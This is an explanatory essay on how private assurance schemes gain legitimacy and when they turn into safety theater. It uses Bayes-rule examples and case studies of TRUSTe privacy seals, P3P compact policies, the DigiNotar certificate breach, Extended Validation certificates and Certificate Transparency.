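# How private AI assurance standards gain legitimacy and when they become safety theater

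## What private assurance standards are and how they gain legitimacy

A private assurance standard is a set of requirements written by a company, consortium or other body outside government. Someone checks a firm or product against those requirements so that others can rely on the result. Such standards exist for forestry, fisheries, coffee growing, card payments and software, and more recently for artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, Content Credentials attach a record of origin to images and video, and AIUC-1, written by a startup, covers AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf).

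Private assurance standards exist because buyers cannot inspect everything they buy. A hospital that licenses software lacks the time and access to examine how the vendor built it, so it relies on someone else's examination, which it usually cannot check either. A standard can therefore become widely used and trusted without reducing the harm it addresses. Use, trust and harm reduction each need separate evidence, and evidence of use is the easiest to get because certifiers can count certificates.

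### One certificate, from standard-setter to buyer

A software vendor that wants a certificate for how it manages information security might buy a copy of a standard set by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its sister body IEC. Their committees draft the text, and national member bodies vote on it. It is a management-system standard, which governs how an organisation runs its processes but sets no level of performance for its products.

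The vendor may hire a consultant to write the policies it lacks. It then hires a certifier, a company that sends auditors to interview staff and review records. Colleagues who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The vendor pays the certifier, which pays the auditors. The vendor keeps paying after certification because the auditors return for surveillance visits and, every third year, for a full recertification.

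Certifiers get their revenue from clients' fees, which ISO's rulebook for certifiers, *Conformity assessment* (2015), calls "a potential threat to impartiality". *Conformity assessment* also warns that a certifier may review its own earlier work, grow too familiar with a client, or give way to intimidation, such as a threat of replacement. Certifiers are left to manage these threats largely internally. They must identify each threat, document how they eliminate or minimise it, and have their top management judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

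Accreditors ban some conduct outright. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, interprets the rules as forbidding any certifier, accredited or not, to sell consultancy on management systems. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditors, bars salespeople whose pay depends on a positive audit from taking any part in certifying clients they brought in. ACCREDIA also singles out certifiers that have few clients, or a single important one, because each renewal then matters a good deal to their income. But none of these rules changes who pays the certifier. They are meant to address certification capture, in which a certifier's judgment bends toward the interests of the firms it certifies. Researchers have tested for this in a field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

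Each country usually has one accreditor, which checks that certifiers are competent and impartial and charges them for the check. Accreditors evaluate one another, with no higher body checking them in the same way. Since 1 January 2026 they have done so under a single global body, a non-profit society registered in New Zealand that replaced two older organisations, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

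The relying party, at the far end of the chain, is anyone who acts on the certificate without having done the check, such as a buyer, patient, insurer or regulator. It pays no one in the chain directly. It can find out whether the vendor holds a valid certificate, but it seldom sees what the auditors found, because the certifier owes the vendor confidentiality. A certificate also guarantees less than many buyers suppose. ISO notes that audits cannot guarantee full conformity because they rely on sampling, and it places responsibility for conforming on the certified firm, not on the certifier.

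ISO uses "attestation" as the general word for issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated conformity, and Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces this usage. A firm's statement about itself is a declaration. Certification is a third party's statement about a firm, process or product, while accreditation is a third party's statement about the body that does the checking. Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, for a signed opinion on a firm's claims about its own controls, such as the SOC 2 reports that software vendors give their customers.

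A compliance mapping, or crosswalk, is a table that links the requirements of one standard or law to those of another. Its author can write one without examining any firm. A vendor that holds a certificate for one standard and points to a mapping onto a law has evidence that it met the standard, and someone's opinion that the two texts overlap.

### Where legitimacy comes from

A private standard-setter lacks a government's power to fine those who ignore its rules, so it depends on legitimacy, the belief of those affected that its standard is a proper one to follow and rely on. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) draws on a large literature to distinguish three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a vendor gets certified because a large customer asks for it. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, for example of the open way a committee wrote the rules.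 Cognitive legitimacy comes when people find the standard comprehensible and take it for granted, so that a procurement officer puts it on the form without thinking about it. A standard can have all three without making anyone safer. Moral legitimacy comes closest to depending on results, but people can approve of a procedure or of good intentions without seeing any results.

Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, used the same distinctions to explain how schemes without state backing acquire authority through the supply chain. Campaigners who could not get a law passed pressed companies to demand certified goods from their suppliers, which gave the suppliers a commercial reason to comply. In forestry, the leading case, environmental groups and their allies set up the Forest Stewardship Council with its own rules after governments failed to agree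 on a global forest convention at the 1992 Rio summit. Industry and forest-owner associations responded with rival schemes that were more flexible and dominated by business.

This kind of scheme has two audiences who want different things. Cashore writes in *Sustainable Businesses in the Global Era* that setting requirements too high puts the firms that adopt them at a disadvantage against competitors, while setting them too low may do nothing about the problem. Schemes usually start with firms that already operate close to the standard and tighten the requirements later. Strategists in the environmental movement then see a standard that works, while evaluators see very little change on the ground. By 2006, support for forest certification was strong among industrial forest companies in Europe and North America but weak in developing countries, several of which had severe illegal logging.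 Cashore also considered forest clearing for palm oil to be entirely beyond certification's reach.

Private standards may tighten over time, because firms that already bear the cost of strict rules have an interest in seeing their less regulated competitors bear it too. This can put those firms on the same side as the campaigners, a pattern political scientists call the California effect. It depends on campaigners keeping up the pressure and on a market integrated enough for that pressure to reach competitors.

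### Rules on paper, practice and results

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt structures that society regards as proper, and that doing so improves their standing and their chances of survival whether or not the structures help them do their work. A No Smoking sign protects a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Economists' forecasts reassure investors even if no one in the firm reads them, and if a plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

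The pull is strongest where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it if it is bad, but they cannot do this with a school's graduates. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations like schools to depend on confidence. Judging the safety of a complex software product seems much more like judging a school than judging a car.

However, official rules are general, so following them to the letter would often get in the way of particular tasks. An organisation that refused the rules, or admitted that it did not follow them, would lose the support they bring. Organisations therefore tend to decouple. They keep the formal structure for outsiders to see, let staff work as circumstances require, and keep inspection light because a searching inspection would expose the gap. Outsiders often accept this, and Meyer and Rowan list accrediting agencies and government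 agencies among those who take credentials at face value. Their article is theoretical. It sets out propositions and suggests ways to test them, but takes no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. People who believe in the formal structure may work hard to make things turn out well in practice.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished the gap between policy and practice from a second gap, between means and ends, where an organisation does what its policy requires but does not achieve the intended result. They argued that this second gap had become more common and more consequential than the first, and that it makes organisations more complex, keeps them in perpetual reform and often draws resources away from their core goals.

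A certification audit can detect when a firm doesn't follow its policy, but not when the policy fails to achieve its purpose. Suppose a vendor's policy requires staff to review access rights every month. If nobody does the reviews, a competent auditor who asks for the records will find out. If staff do every review but intruders keep getting in by another route, the auditor will find nothing wrong, because the vendor has met the standard. More auditing, or more honest auditing, would not help in the second case. Someone would have to find out whether firms that do the reviews suffer fewer intrusions.

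Few studies test whether a better development process leads to better outcomes, and designers of new schemes tend to assume that it does. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a method for outside assessors to examine both how a team developed an AI system and what the system produces. They tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing allocation tool, and interviewed six experts. The results gave early signs that the method is usable and uncovers real issues. However, they say they relied on the widely accepted premise that a better process causes better outcomes and did not try to show it, noting that a proper test would take long studies across many fields.

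In the 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread from company accounts into hospitals, universities and much of public life. As it spread, auditors looked less at the work itself and more at the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations in turn changed what they did so that it left a trail auditors could follow. Power thought such audits reassured people more reliably than they informed them.

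### Safety theater and how to test for it

In the 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, the security writer Bruce Schneier used the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer but do little or nothing to make them safer. By extension, safety theater is assurance that raises confidence without a matching fall in risk. Confidence and risk can both be measured, at least in principle, and simple arithmetic shows how one can change without the other.

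Suppose all 1,000 vendors in a market apply to the same certifier, and 200 of them are unsafe. The certifier passes 95% of the safe vendors. The value of the certificate then depends on how many unsafe vendors the certifier also passes.

| | Certifier passes 20% of unsafe vendors | Certifier passes 90% of unsafe vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Safe vendors certified | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe vendors certified | 40 | 180 |
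| Unsafe share of certified vendors | 5% | about 19% |
| Unsafe share of refused vendors | 80% | about 33% |

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(unsafe | certified) = P(certified | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ P(certified)

For the strict certifier, the risk is 0.20 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 5%. For the lax one, it is 0.90 × 0.20 ÷ 0.94, or about 19%. A buyer who picked a vendor at random would face a 20% risk, so the lax certifier's mark provides almost no information. How informative a certificate is depends on the ratio between the pass rates for safe and unsafe vendors. If a certifier passes both equally often, its certificate gives the buyer no information about a vendor's safety, however many applicants it rejects.

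If buyers mistake the lax certifier for a strict one, they believe they face a risk of 5% when they actually face 19%. The certificate is then safety theater, because their estimate of the risk has dropped by fifteen percentage points while the risk itself has dropped by less than one. If the buyers knew how lax the certifier was, the certificate would waste the vendors' money but would not be theater, because nobody's confidence would have risen. Testing for safety theater therefore requires measuring both what relying parties believe about certified firms and how often those firms cause harm compared with similar uncertified firms. The firms have to be similar because, outside this example, they choose whether to apply for certification.

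Certification can be safety theater without any fraud. A certifier that passes 90% of unsafe vendors may be corrupt, or it may be scrupulously applying a standard whose requirements unsafe vendors can meet nearly as easily as safe ones. The buyer's risk is 19% in both cases. Meyer and Rowan described the confidence that ceremony generates as "in no way fraudulent", and the people who sell, audit and hold an empty certificate may all believe in it.

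The example so far treats certification only as a way of sorting vendors, so all 200 unsafe vendors stay in the market even under the strict certifier. Harm falls if buyers leave the vendors that failed, or if those vendors fix their faults in order to pass. If half of the 160 unsafe vendors that the strict certifier refuses fix their faults, the number of unsafe vendors drops from 200 to 120. The lax certifier refuses only 20 unsafe vendors. The other 180 are already certified, so certification gives them no reason to change.

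## Web privacy seals and machine-readable privacy policies

People who typed their details into a website in the late 1990s could not see what the site did with them. Two private schemes were meant to help. TRUSTe, a non-profit organisation, licensed a privacy seal that websites could display. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, designed P3P, a format that let a site state its privacy policy in code for browsers to read. Many websites adopted one or the other, and researchers later examined how well the seals and coded policies worked.

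### TRUSTe and the promise of self-regulation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and CommerceNet, an industry consortium, launched TRUSTe in June 1997. Its mission, according to Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy* (2011), was to encourage websites to disclose their privacy policies, and a site that did so and paid a licence fee could display TRUSTe's seal. At first TRUSTe required only that a site have a policy, so a site that openly sold its visitors' details could in principle have qualified.

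TRUSTe tightened its licence in December 1998. In *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999), two staff members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, described the new terms to Congress. Sites now had to meet standards for notice, choice, access and security, which meant telling visitors what data they collected, offering some choice over its use, letting people see their own data and protecting it. TRUSTe monitored changes to privacy statements and planted traceable entries in sites' databases to see whether the sites honoured requests for removal. If it suspected a breach, it could call in an outside auditing firm.

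Websites hoped the seal would attract customers, and it also helped them hold off a privacy law. An FTC survey in 1998 found that 92% of US commercial sites collected personal information, while only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The FTC then outlined a possible privacy law for Congress in case the industry failed to regulate itself. A year later it decided that legislation was "not appropriate at this time", and Landesberg and Mazzarella counted the seal programmes among the encouraging developments. CBS News reported the decision as a victory for online companies, which had feared the cost of mandatory rules.

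TRUSTe had just over 500 licensees at that point. Its main rival was a privacy seal that appeared on 42 sites and came from the Better Business Bureaus (BBB), business-backed bodies that handle consumer complaints. The FTC had approved of the seals because of what they required, before anyone had tested their results, and it conceded that it was too early to judge whether such programmes would enforce their rules.

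The FTC changed its mind within a year. Its report *Privacy Online* (2000) found that 8% of a random sample of busy sites displayed a privacy seal, as did 45% of the most popular sites. The commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law, but Congress passed no general privacy law in response. More than a decade later, Cranor's *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2013) still described US privacy law as a patchwork. TRUSTe continued to operate, reporting seal revenue of $3.1 million for 2004 and 2,598 participating websites in September 2006. In July 2008 it transferred its assets to a new for-profit company.

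### Were certified sites more trustworthy?

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2009) of Harvard Business School tested whether websites with privacy seals were more trustworthy than those without. He matched the membership lists of TRUSTe and the BBB privacy programme against roughly half a million of the web's most visited sites. He measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems entered a fresh email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. The systems also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer, scanned for spyware, and looked for scams and excessive pop-ups.

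| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBB privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBB privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He made this comparison because members might run complex sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. They also did worse after he allowed for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

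TRUSTe objected to the measure, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. It added that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme and that its database had listed a third site by mistake. The objection about privacy has some merit. TRUSTe's website seal set no limit on how much email a site could send or on what its downloads could contain, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepted that the tests and the rules did not match. He argued that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice, and that SiteAdvisor tested for things they would mind. If he is right about users, the seal misled them, but his figures do not show whether certified sites broke their privacy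 promises more often than other sites did.

The BBB's result looks better but rests on three bad sites, and the difference could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was unfavourable to BBB members, though it was not statistically significant either. Unlike TRUSTe's seal, the BBB's did not clearly attract worse sites. The BBB required applicants to be members of a local bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints, and it examined them in detail, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves. The BBB's process was slow. When the BBB closed the programme to new applicants, it had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants. Galexia (2008) described TRUSTe as the only large-scale privacy seal left.

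TRUSTe seldom punished its members. Edelman counted 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, none of which had led TRUSTe to require a change at a member site, and found only two revocations reported in ten years. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. The New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users, though its privacy policy promised not to. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman attributed such leniency to certifiers' incentives, because they earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away.

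### How a certificate can mark the riskier firms

Edelman attributed certified sites' worse record to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mostly the people or firms that the other side would least like to deal with. For example, drivers who expect to crash want more insurance. Similarly, a website with something to hide may want a seal more than a well-known shop that people already trust. Lenient checks alone cannot explain the result, because a certifier that approved everyone who asked would still have members like the market as a whole if good and bad firms asked equally often.

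The market of 1,000 vendors, 200 of them unsafe, shows how large the effect can be. The lax certifier passes 90% of the unsafe vendors that apply and 95% of the safe ones. When every vendor applied, the certified vendors were slightly safer than average. Suppose instead that 60% of unsafe vendors apply but only 30% of safe vendors do.

| | Unsafe vendors | Safe vendors | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
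| Whole market | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Applicants | 120 | 240 | about 33% |
| Certified | 108 | 228 | about 32% |
| Not certified | 92 | 572 | about 14% |

A buyer who insists on a certificate now faces more than twice the risk of a buyer who avoids one. Certification has steered trusting buyers towards the 200 unsafe vendors, although it has not made any vendor worse or added to that number.

As Edelman noted, a certificate is a good sign only if safe vendors are more likely than unsafe ones to end up with one, which depends on who applies as well as on who passes. Here a safe vendor's chance of being certified is 0.30 × 0.95, or 28.5%, and an unsafe vendor's is 0.60 × 0.90, or 54%. The certifier would have to cut its pass rate for unsafe applicants from 90% to 47.5%, rejecting more than half of them, just to make the two chances equal. With the same applicants, the strict certifier, which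 passes 20% of unsafe ones, does produce a useful certificate: about 10% of the vendors it certifies are unsafe, against 24% of the others.

If buyers understood this, they would ignore the lax certificate and vendors would stop paying for it, yet TRUSTe's seal survived for years. Edelman suggested that users learn slowly, so a good first group of members lends its reputation to those who join later. The data fit this account. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. (The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% above, apparently because it includes members with little traffic.) However, Edelman had no record of sites' behavior in earlier years and judged all of them by their current conduct.

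### The missed annual reviews

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member each year. The FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015) alleged that TRUSTe skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The reviews were supposed to catch changes such as a new use of personal data or a new owner. The FTC also alleged that, years after TRUSTe became a for-profit company, it recertified clients whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit, in wording TRUSTe had written for them.

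This was the simpler kind of decoupling, between a rule and daily practice, and it happened at the certifier. Website visitors had little chance of noticing, because clicking on the seal to confirm that it was valid opened a page run by TRUSTe itself. The FTC did not allege that the unreviewed sites had mistreated anyone's data, so the case is evidence about TRUSTe's checking but does not measure harm to users.

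TRUSTe agreed to settle with the FTC in November 2014. Under the settlement the FTC announced, TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, about 6% of its seal revenue for 2004 alone, and stop misrepresenting how and when it certified companies. It also took on extra reporting duties for its children's privacy seal, which had official standing under a federal law. The Center for Digital Democracy, acting for several consumer and child-health groups, called for stronger sanctions, but the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

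### P3P and Internet Explorer's cookie filter

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) had no certifier. A website answered a standard set of multiple-choice questions about how it handled data and published the answers in code (Cover Pages, 2002). A browser could then compare the answers with its user's preferences, so people would not have to read long policies. The W3C began formal work in 1997 and published the standard in April 2002. Nobody checked the answers, so a P3P policy was only a declaration in ISO's sense.

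Most sites would have had little reason to adopt P3P, but Microsoft gave some of them a strong one. Its Internet Explorer browser used P3P to decide which cookies to accept. Cookies are small pieces of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser, and advertising networks use them to follow people from one site to another. Sites could send a "compact policy" with each cookie, a string of short codes that summarised how they used the data. By default, Internet Explorer blocked a cookie from a third party, such as an advertiser, if it had no compact policy or if the policy showed that the third party collected identifiable information without offering a choice. According to Cranor, who had worked on the standard, advertising networks then adopted P3P widely, as did about a third of the most popular websites.

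Sites benefited from sending a policy that would pass the filter, whether or not the policy was true. People saw this before the standard was final. In January 2002, Cranor (2002) objected on a W3C mailing list to a proposal for a compact policy that would satisfy the filter while including an extra code that basically meant "just kidding".

Eight years later, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and wrote software to look for missing, invalid or contradictory codes. They found errors in 11,176, or 34%. Some large web hosts repeated the same mistake across many sites, and counting each domain once lowered the share to 24%. About 98% of the faulty policies still got past Internet Explorer's default filter, because the browser looked only for combinations of codes on its list of bad ones and did not check whether the required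 codes were present or whether the codes existed. Amazon's policy consisted of the invented code "AMZN", and Facebook's policy in 2009 was "HONK".

Many errors were probably honest mistakes, such as swapped letters, but others could be traced to a source. Leon and colleagues found one faulty policy, which appeared 2,756 times, on a Microsoft support page that recommended it as a way around a cookie problem. Another policy, which a technical blog had promoted as a trick for getting past the filter, appeared 4,360 times and contained no errors that the software could detect. The researchers examined 30 of the sites that used it. Half had no readable privacy policy, and none of the other sites' policies properly matched the code. The true rate of false policies was therefore probably well above 34%.

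Of the 391 TRUSTe-certified sites that had compact policies, 134 (34%) had errors, the same rate as in the whole sample. TRUSTe acknowledged that it did not check P3P in its reviews and did not expect to start.

### Why P3P faded

Cranor mainly blamed a lack of incentives. Government pressure had led to P3P, but by the time the standard came out in 2002, that pressure had eased and industry had largely lost interest. The W3C closed the working group in 2006 because too few companies took part. Firefox, Safari and Chrome never built in P3P.

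TRUSTe's president blamed barriers to implementation and "disregard by consumers", but consumers could hardly disregard something they had never seen. Internet Explorer's menus did not mention P3P, and when Cranor informally polled her lecture audiences, almost nobody outside privacy circles had heard of it. Her research group ran a laboratory study in which 89 people used a search engine to buy goods with their own credit cards. When the search results showed privacy ratings, a significant number paid more to buy from sites with better policies. Without the ratings, most bought from the cheapest site. People were willing to act on privacy information when they could see it while choosing, though they may behave differently in everyday browsing.

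P3P also put sites that described their practices accurately at a disadvantage. A compact policy lumped all of a site's data together, so a site that shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details private had to state that it shared both. Internet Explorer accepted Facebook's cookies on other sites with a meaningless compact policy, but Cranor thought it would probably have blocked them if the policy had been accurate.

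Microsoft could have changed this by having the browser reject malformed policies. Leon and colleagues expected companies to then correct their errors, though perhaps by replacing them with errors that were harder to detect. Browser makers have used similar leverage over website security certificates. A browser can check whether a policy is well formed but not what a company does with data on its own servers, so someone else would have had to punish false statements. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by June 2012 none had publicly taken action over one.

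After the 2010 study, Facebook replaced its compact policy with an English sentence stating that it did not have one, and Internet Explorer kept accepting Facebook's cookies. Microsoft removed P3P from Internet Explorer 11 when it released Windows 10, according to webhint's *No P3P headers*.

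## Website security certificates and the browsers that police them

Browser makers have been much stricter about the certificates that websites use to prove their identity than Microsoft was about P3P codes. If a browser rejects a site's certificate, visitors see a full-page warning, which no bank or shop can tolerate for long. This gives browser makers power over the companies that issue the certificates, because nobody will pay for one that browsers reject.

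### How an authority vouches for a website

Someone who types a bank's address into a browser wants to reach the bank's server, not an impostor's. To identify itself, the server uses two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key, which anyone can use to check that a message came from the holder of the private key. An impostor can make a pair of keys too, so the browser needs someone to confirm that a public key belongs to the bank's address.

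A certificate authority (CA) does this. The bank sends the CA its public key and proves that it controls the web address, for example by placing a file the CA chooses on its site. The CA then signs a certificate, a small file that contains the address, the public key and an expiry date. When a visitor arrives, the bank's server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the address, the date and the CA's signature.

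To check the signature, the browser needs the CA's public key. That key may come in a second certificate signed by another CA, and so on up a chain. As *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) describes, the chain must end at a CA that the browser already trusts. The list of these trusted CAs is called a root store. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each maintain one and set their own rules for it, much as the consortium behind Content Credentials keeps a trust list for media.

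The usual "domain-validated" certificate shows only that its holder controls the site's address. A fraudster who registers a lookalike address can get one as easily as a bank can.

The system also has a serious weakness because any CA in the root store can sign a certificate for any website, even without the owner's request. A software buyer who distrusts lax certifiers can insist on a strict one, but a bank gains much less by choosing a careful CA because an attacker can go to the most careless one in the root store.

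### The CA/Browser Forum and the audits

CAs and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body founded in 2005. The rules cover the issuing and cancelling of certificates, including how a CA must check an applicant and how quickly it must cancel a faulty certificate. A proposal passes if two-thirds of the voting CAs and more than half of the voting browser makers support it. The Forum can't punish anyone, but browser makers require CAs to follow its rules to stay in their root stores.

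Browser makers also require regular audits, mostly under one of two schemes. Accounting bodies in the United States and Canada developed WebTrust, in which an accountant gives a signed opinion on a CA's controls. ETSI, a European standards body, publishes requirements, and a certifier can certify that a CA meets them. The CA pays the auditor under both schemes, as the software vendor does in ordinary certification. But here the relying parties are browser makers, who act on behalf of millions of users and can demand more evidence or drop a CA despite a clean audit.

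### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. In December 2008, PricewaterhouseCoopers auditor de Bruijn (2008) reported on its controls, warning that errors or fraud might go undetected and that the report's conclusions might not hold in future. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) gave DigiNotar's management system a three-year certificate against the ETSI requirements, with yearly surveillance audits.

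An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, less than eight months later. According to *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's reconstruction of the breach (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared certificates with office records. It cancelled the forgeries it could find and hired a security firm, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the breach.

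DigiNotar had missed at least one forged certificate. Investigators identified 531 and could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the compromised servers. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* by Prins (2011), listed forgeries for Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA.

In August someone used a forged Google certificate to intercept traffic in Iran. The attacker probably planted false entries in the servers that translate web addresses into network locations, so that people trying to reach Google were sent to a different machine. Their browsers accepted the forged certificate because DigiNotar was in the root store. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 network addresses from which browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid, 95% of them in Iran. The number of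 people affected is uncertain because several users can share one address and some older browsers didn't make this check.

Chrome exposed the attack because Google had built in an extra check for certificates on its own sites. An Iranian Gmail user saw the resulting warning and posted about it on 28 August, seven weeks after the first forgery. DigiNotar cancelled the certificate the next day.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed DigiNotar completely. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explained that DigiNotar had known of forged certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, that nobody knew how many existed, and that attackers were already using them. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first spared the certificates for public services, but it dropped the exemption after the government investigated and withdrew its assurance that they were safe. Other browser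 makers removed DigiNotar too, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

Comodo, a much larger CA, had also issued forged certificates after a breach that March, but browsers continued to trust its certificates. Mozilla pointed out that Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it immediately. Several readers of Mozilla's post thought this too lenient. Another reader replied that removing CAs that admit to a breach would teach the others to keep quiet.

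### What the audits had missed

Prins found that all of DigiNotar's CA servers could be reached with a single username and a weak password. The public web servers ran outdated software, and none of the servers Fox-IT investigated had antivirus protection. It is hard to believe that a thorough technical inspection would have missed all of these basic faults.

Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked on a Mozilla mailing list whether Mozilla would continue to accept PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson replied that this had not yet been decided. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, saw three possible explanations: DigiNotar might have hidden things from the auditors, the auditors might have done poor work, or a certificate authority might be able to pass a proper audit despite major flaws in its systems. In the third case, meeting the audit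 standard would not ensure security, and better auditors could not have fixed that.

The participants could not tell which explanation was right because Mozilla received only a short statement from the auditor, not the full audit report. Schultze suggested requiring more disclosure. Lucas Adamski proposed suspending auditors whose clients suffered a breach, to give them a reason to care about more than repeat business. The suspension would last six months the first time and a year the second, and would be permanent the third. Mozilla did act against an auditor in 2016, when it stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office after finding that the Chinese CA WoSign had backdated certificates.

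### Extended Validation and the green bar

One of the DigiNotar authorities that the intruder misused issued Extended Validation (EV) certificates, a more expensive type meant to give users stronger assurance. The CA/Browser Forum wrote the rules for them. An applicant goes through days or weeks of checks that tie its web address to a legally registered company, and browsers used to display the company's name beside the address, often in green. The main purpose was to tell users which legal entity they were dealing with, though the rules never required that entity to be honest. A secondary purpose was to combat phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into giving away passwords.

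Names could also mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got an EV certificate for it, although a well-known payments firm with the same name already existed in another state.

EV could protect people from phishing only if they noticed when the company name was missing. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested this on Chrome users. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the EV indicator from a random 1% of users of its main version, and the researchers compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group included millions of installations.

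| | Indicator shown | Indicator hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to EV pages, as a share of all page visits | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Forms submitted per 100 visits to EV pages | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Suggested card details that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads per 100 visits to EV pages | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Visits on which users opened the site-information box | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Users clicked the indicator more when it was there, but most did nothing with the box that opened, so they may have been curious or clicked by accident. The researchers also looked separately at the 20 most visited EV sites. At one of them, users without the indicator made about 14 visits each, compared with 19 for users who had it. Ordinary variation in browsing might explain the gap.

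The experiment resembles an attack in which a fake site copies a real one perfectly except for the EV certificate. It doesn't show how people react when the web address also looks odd, which is when a missing company name might make them look twice. It also measured behaviour on genuine sites, so it didn't count how many people phishing sites caught.

Surveys gave similar results. The researchers showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a PayPal or HSBC login page, some with the wrong country code beside the company name. The wrong code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and no more than 8% in any group mentioned it. The Register (2019) reported that in another of the researchers' surveys, 85% saw nothing strange about a Google login page with a suspicious address.

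In autumn 2019, Google and Mozilla moved the company name from the address bar to a box that users have to click to open. Safari had already stopped showing it. The PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019) called the change a mistake, arguing that users cannot protect their privacy without knowing who is asking for their passwords. The consortium's members included CAs that sold EV certificates, while the researchers behind the Chrome experiment all worked for Google. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info*, which sets out Google's reasons, concedes that no single study proves the indicator useless but points to a decade of research with similar results.

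The PKI Consortium is right that EV certificates contain useful information. A phishing site would struggle to get one in a bank's exact legal name, so EV sites may well be safer than others. But phishing sites did not need one, because their victims did not notice it was missing. Even an accurate certificate cannot reduce harm if people behave the same way without it.

### Certificate Transparency

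Google's extra check in 2011 protected only a few sites. According to *F-PKI* (2021), Google created Certificate Transparency after DigiNotar and other failures. This system of public logs lets anyone look up the certificates that CAs have issued for a website.

Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends a draft to at least two logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Chrome has required logging for EV certificates since 2015 and for all newly issued certificates since 2018.

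The logs are built so that an operator cannot quietly remove an entry. Software turns each certificate into a short fingerprint, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until a single one represents the whole log. Changing any certificate changes the final fingerprint. To prove that one certificate is in a log of n entries, the operator needs only about log₂ n fingerprints, or roughly 30 for a log of a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

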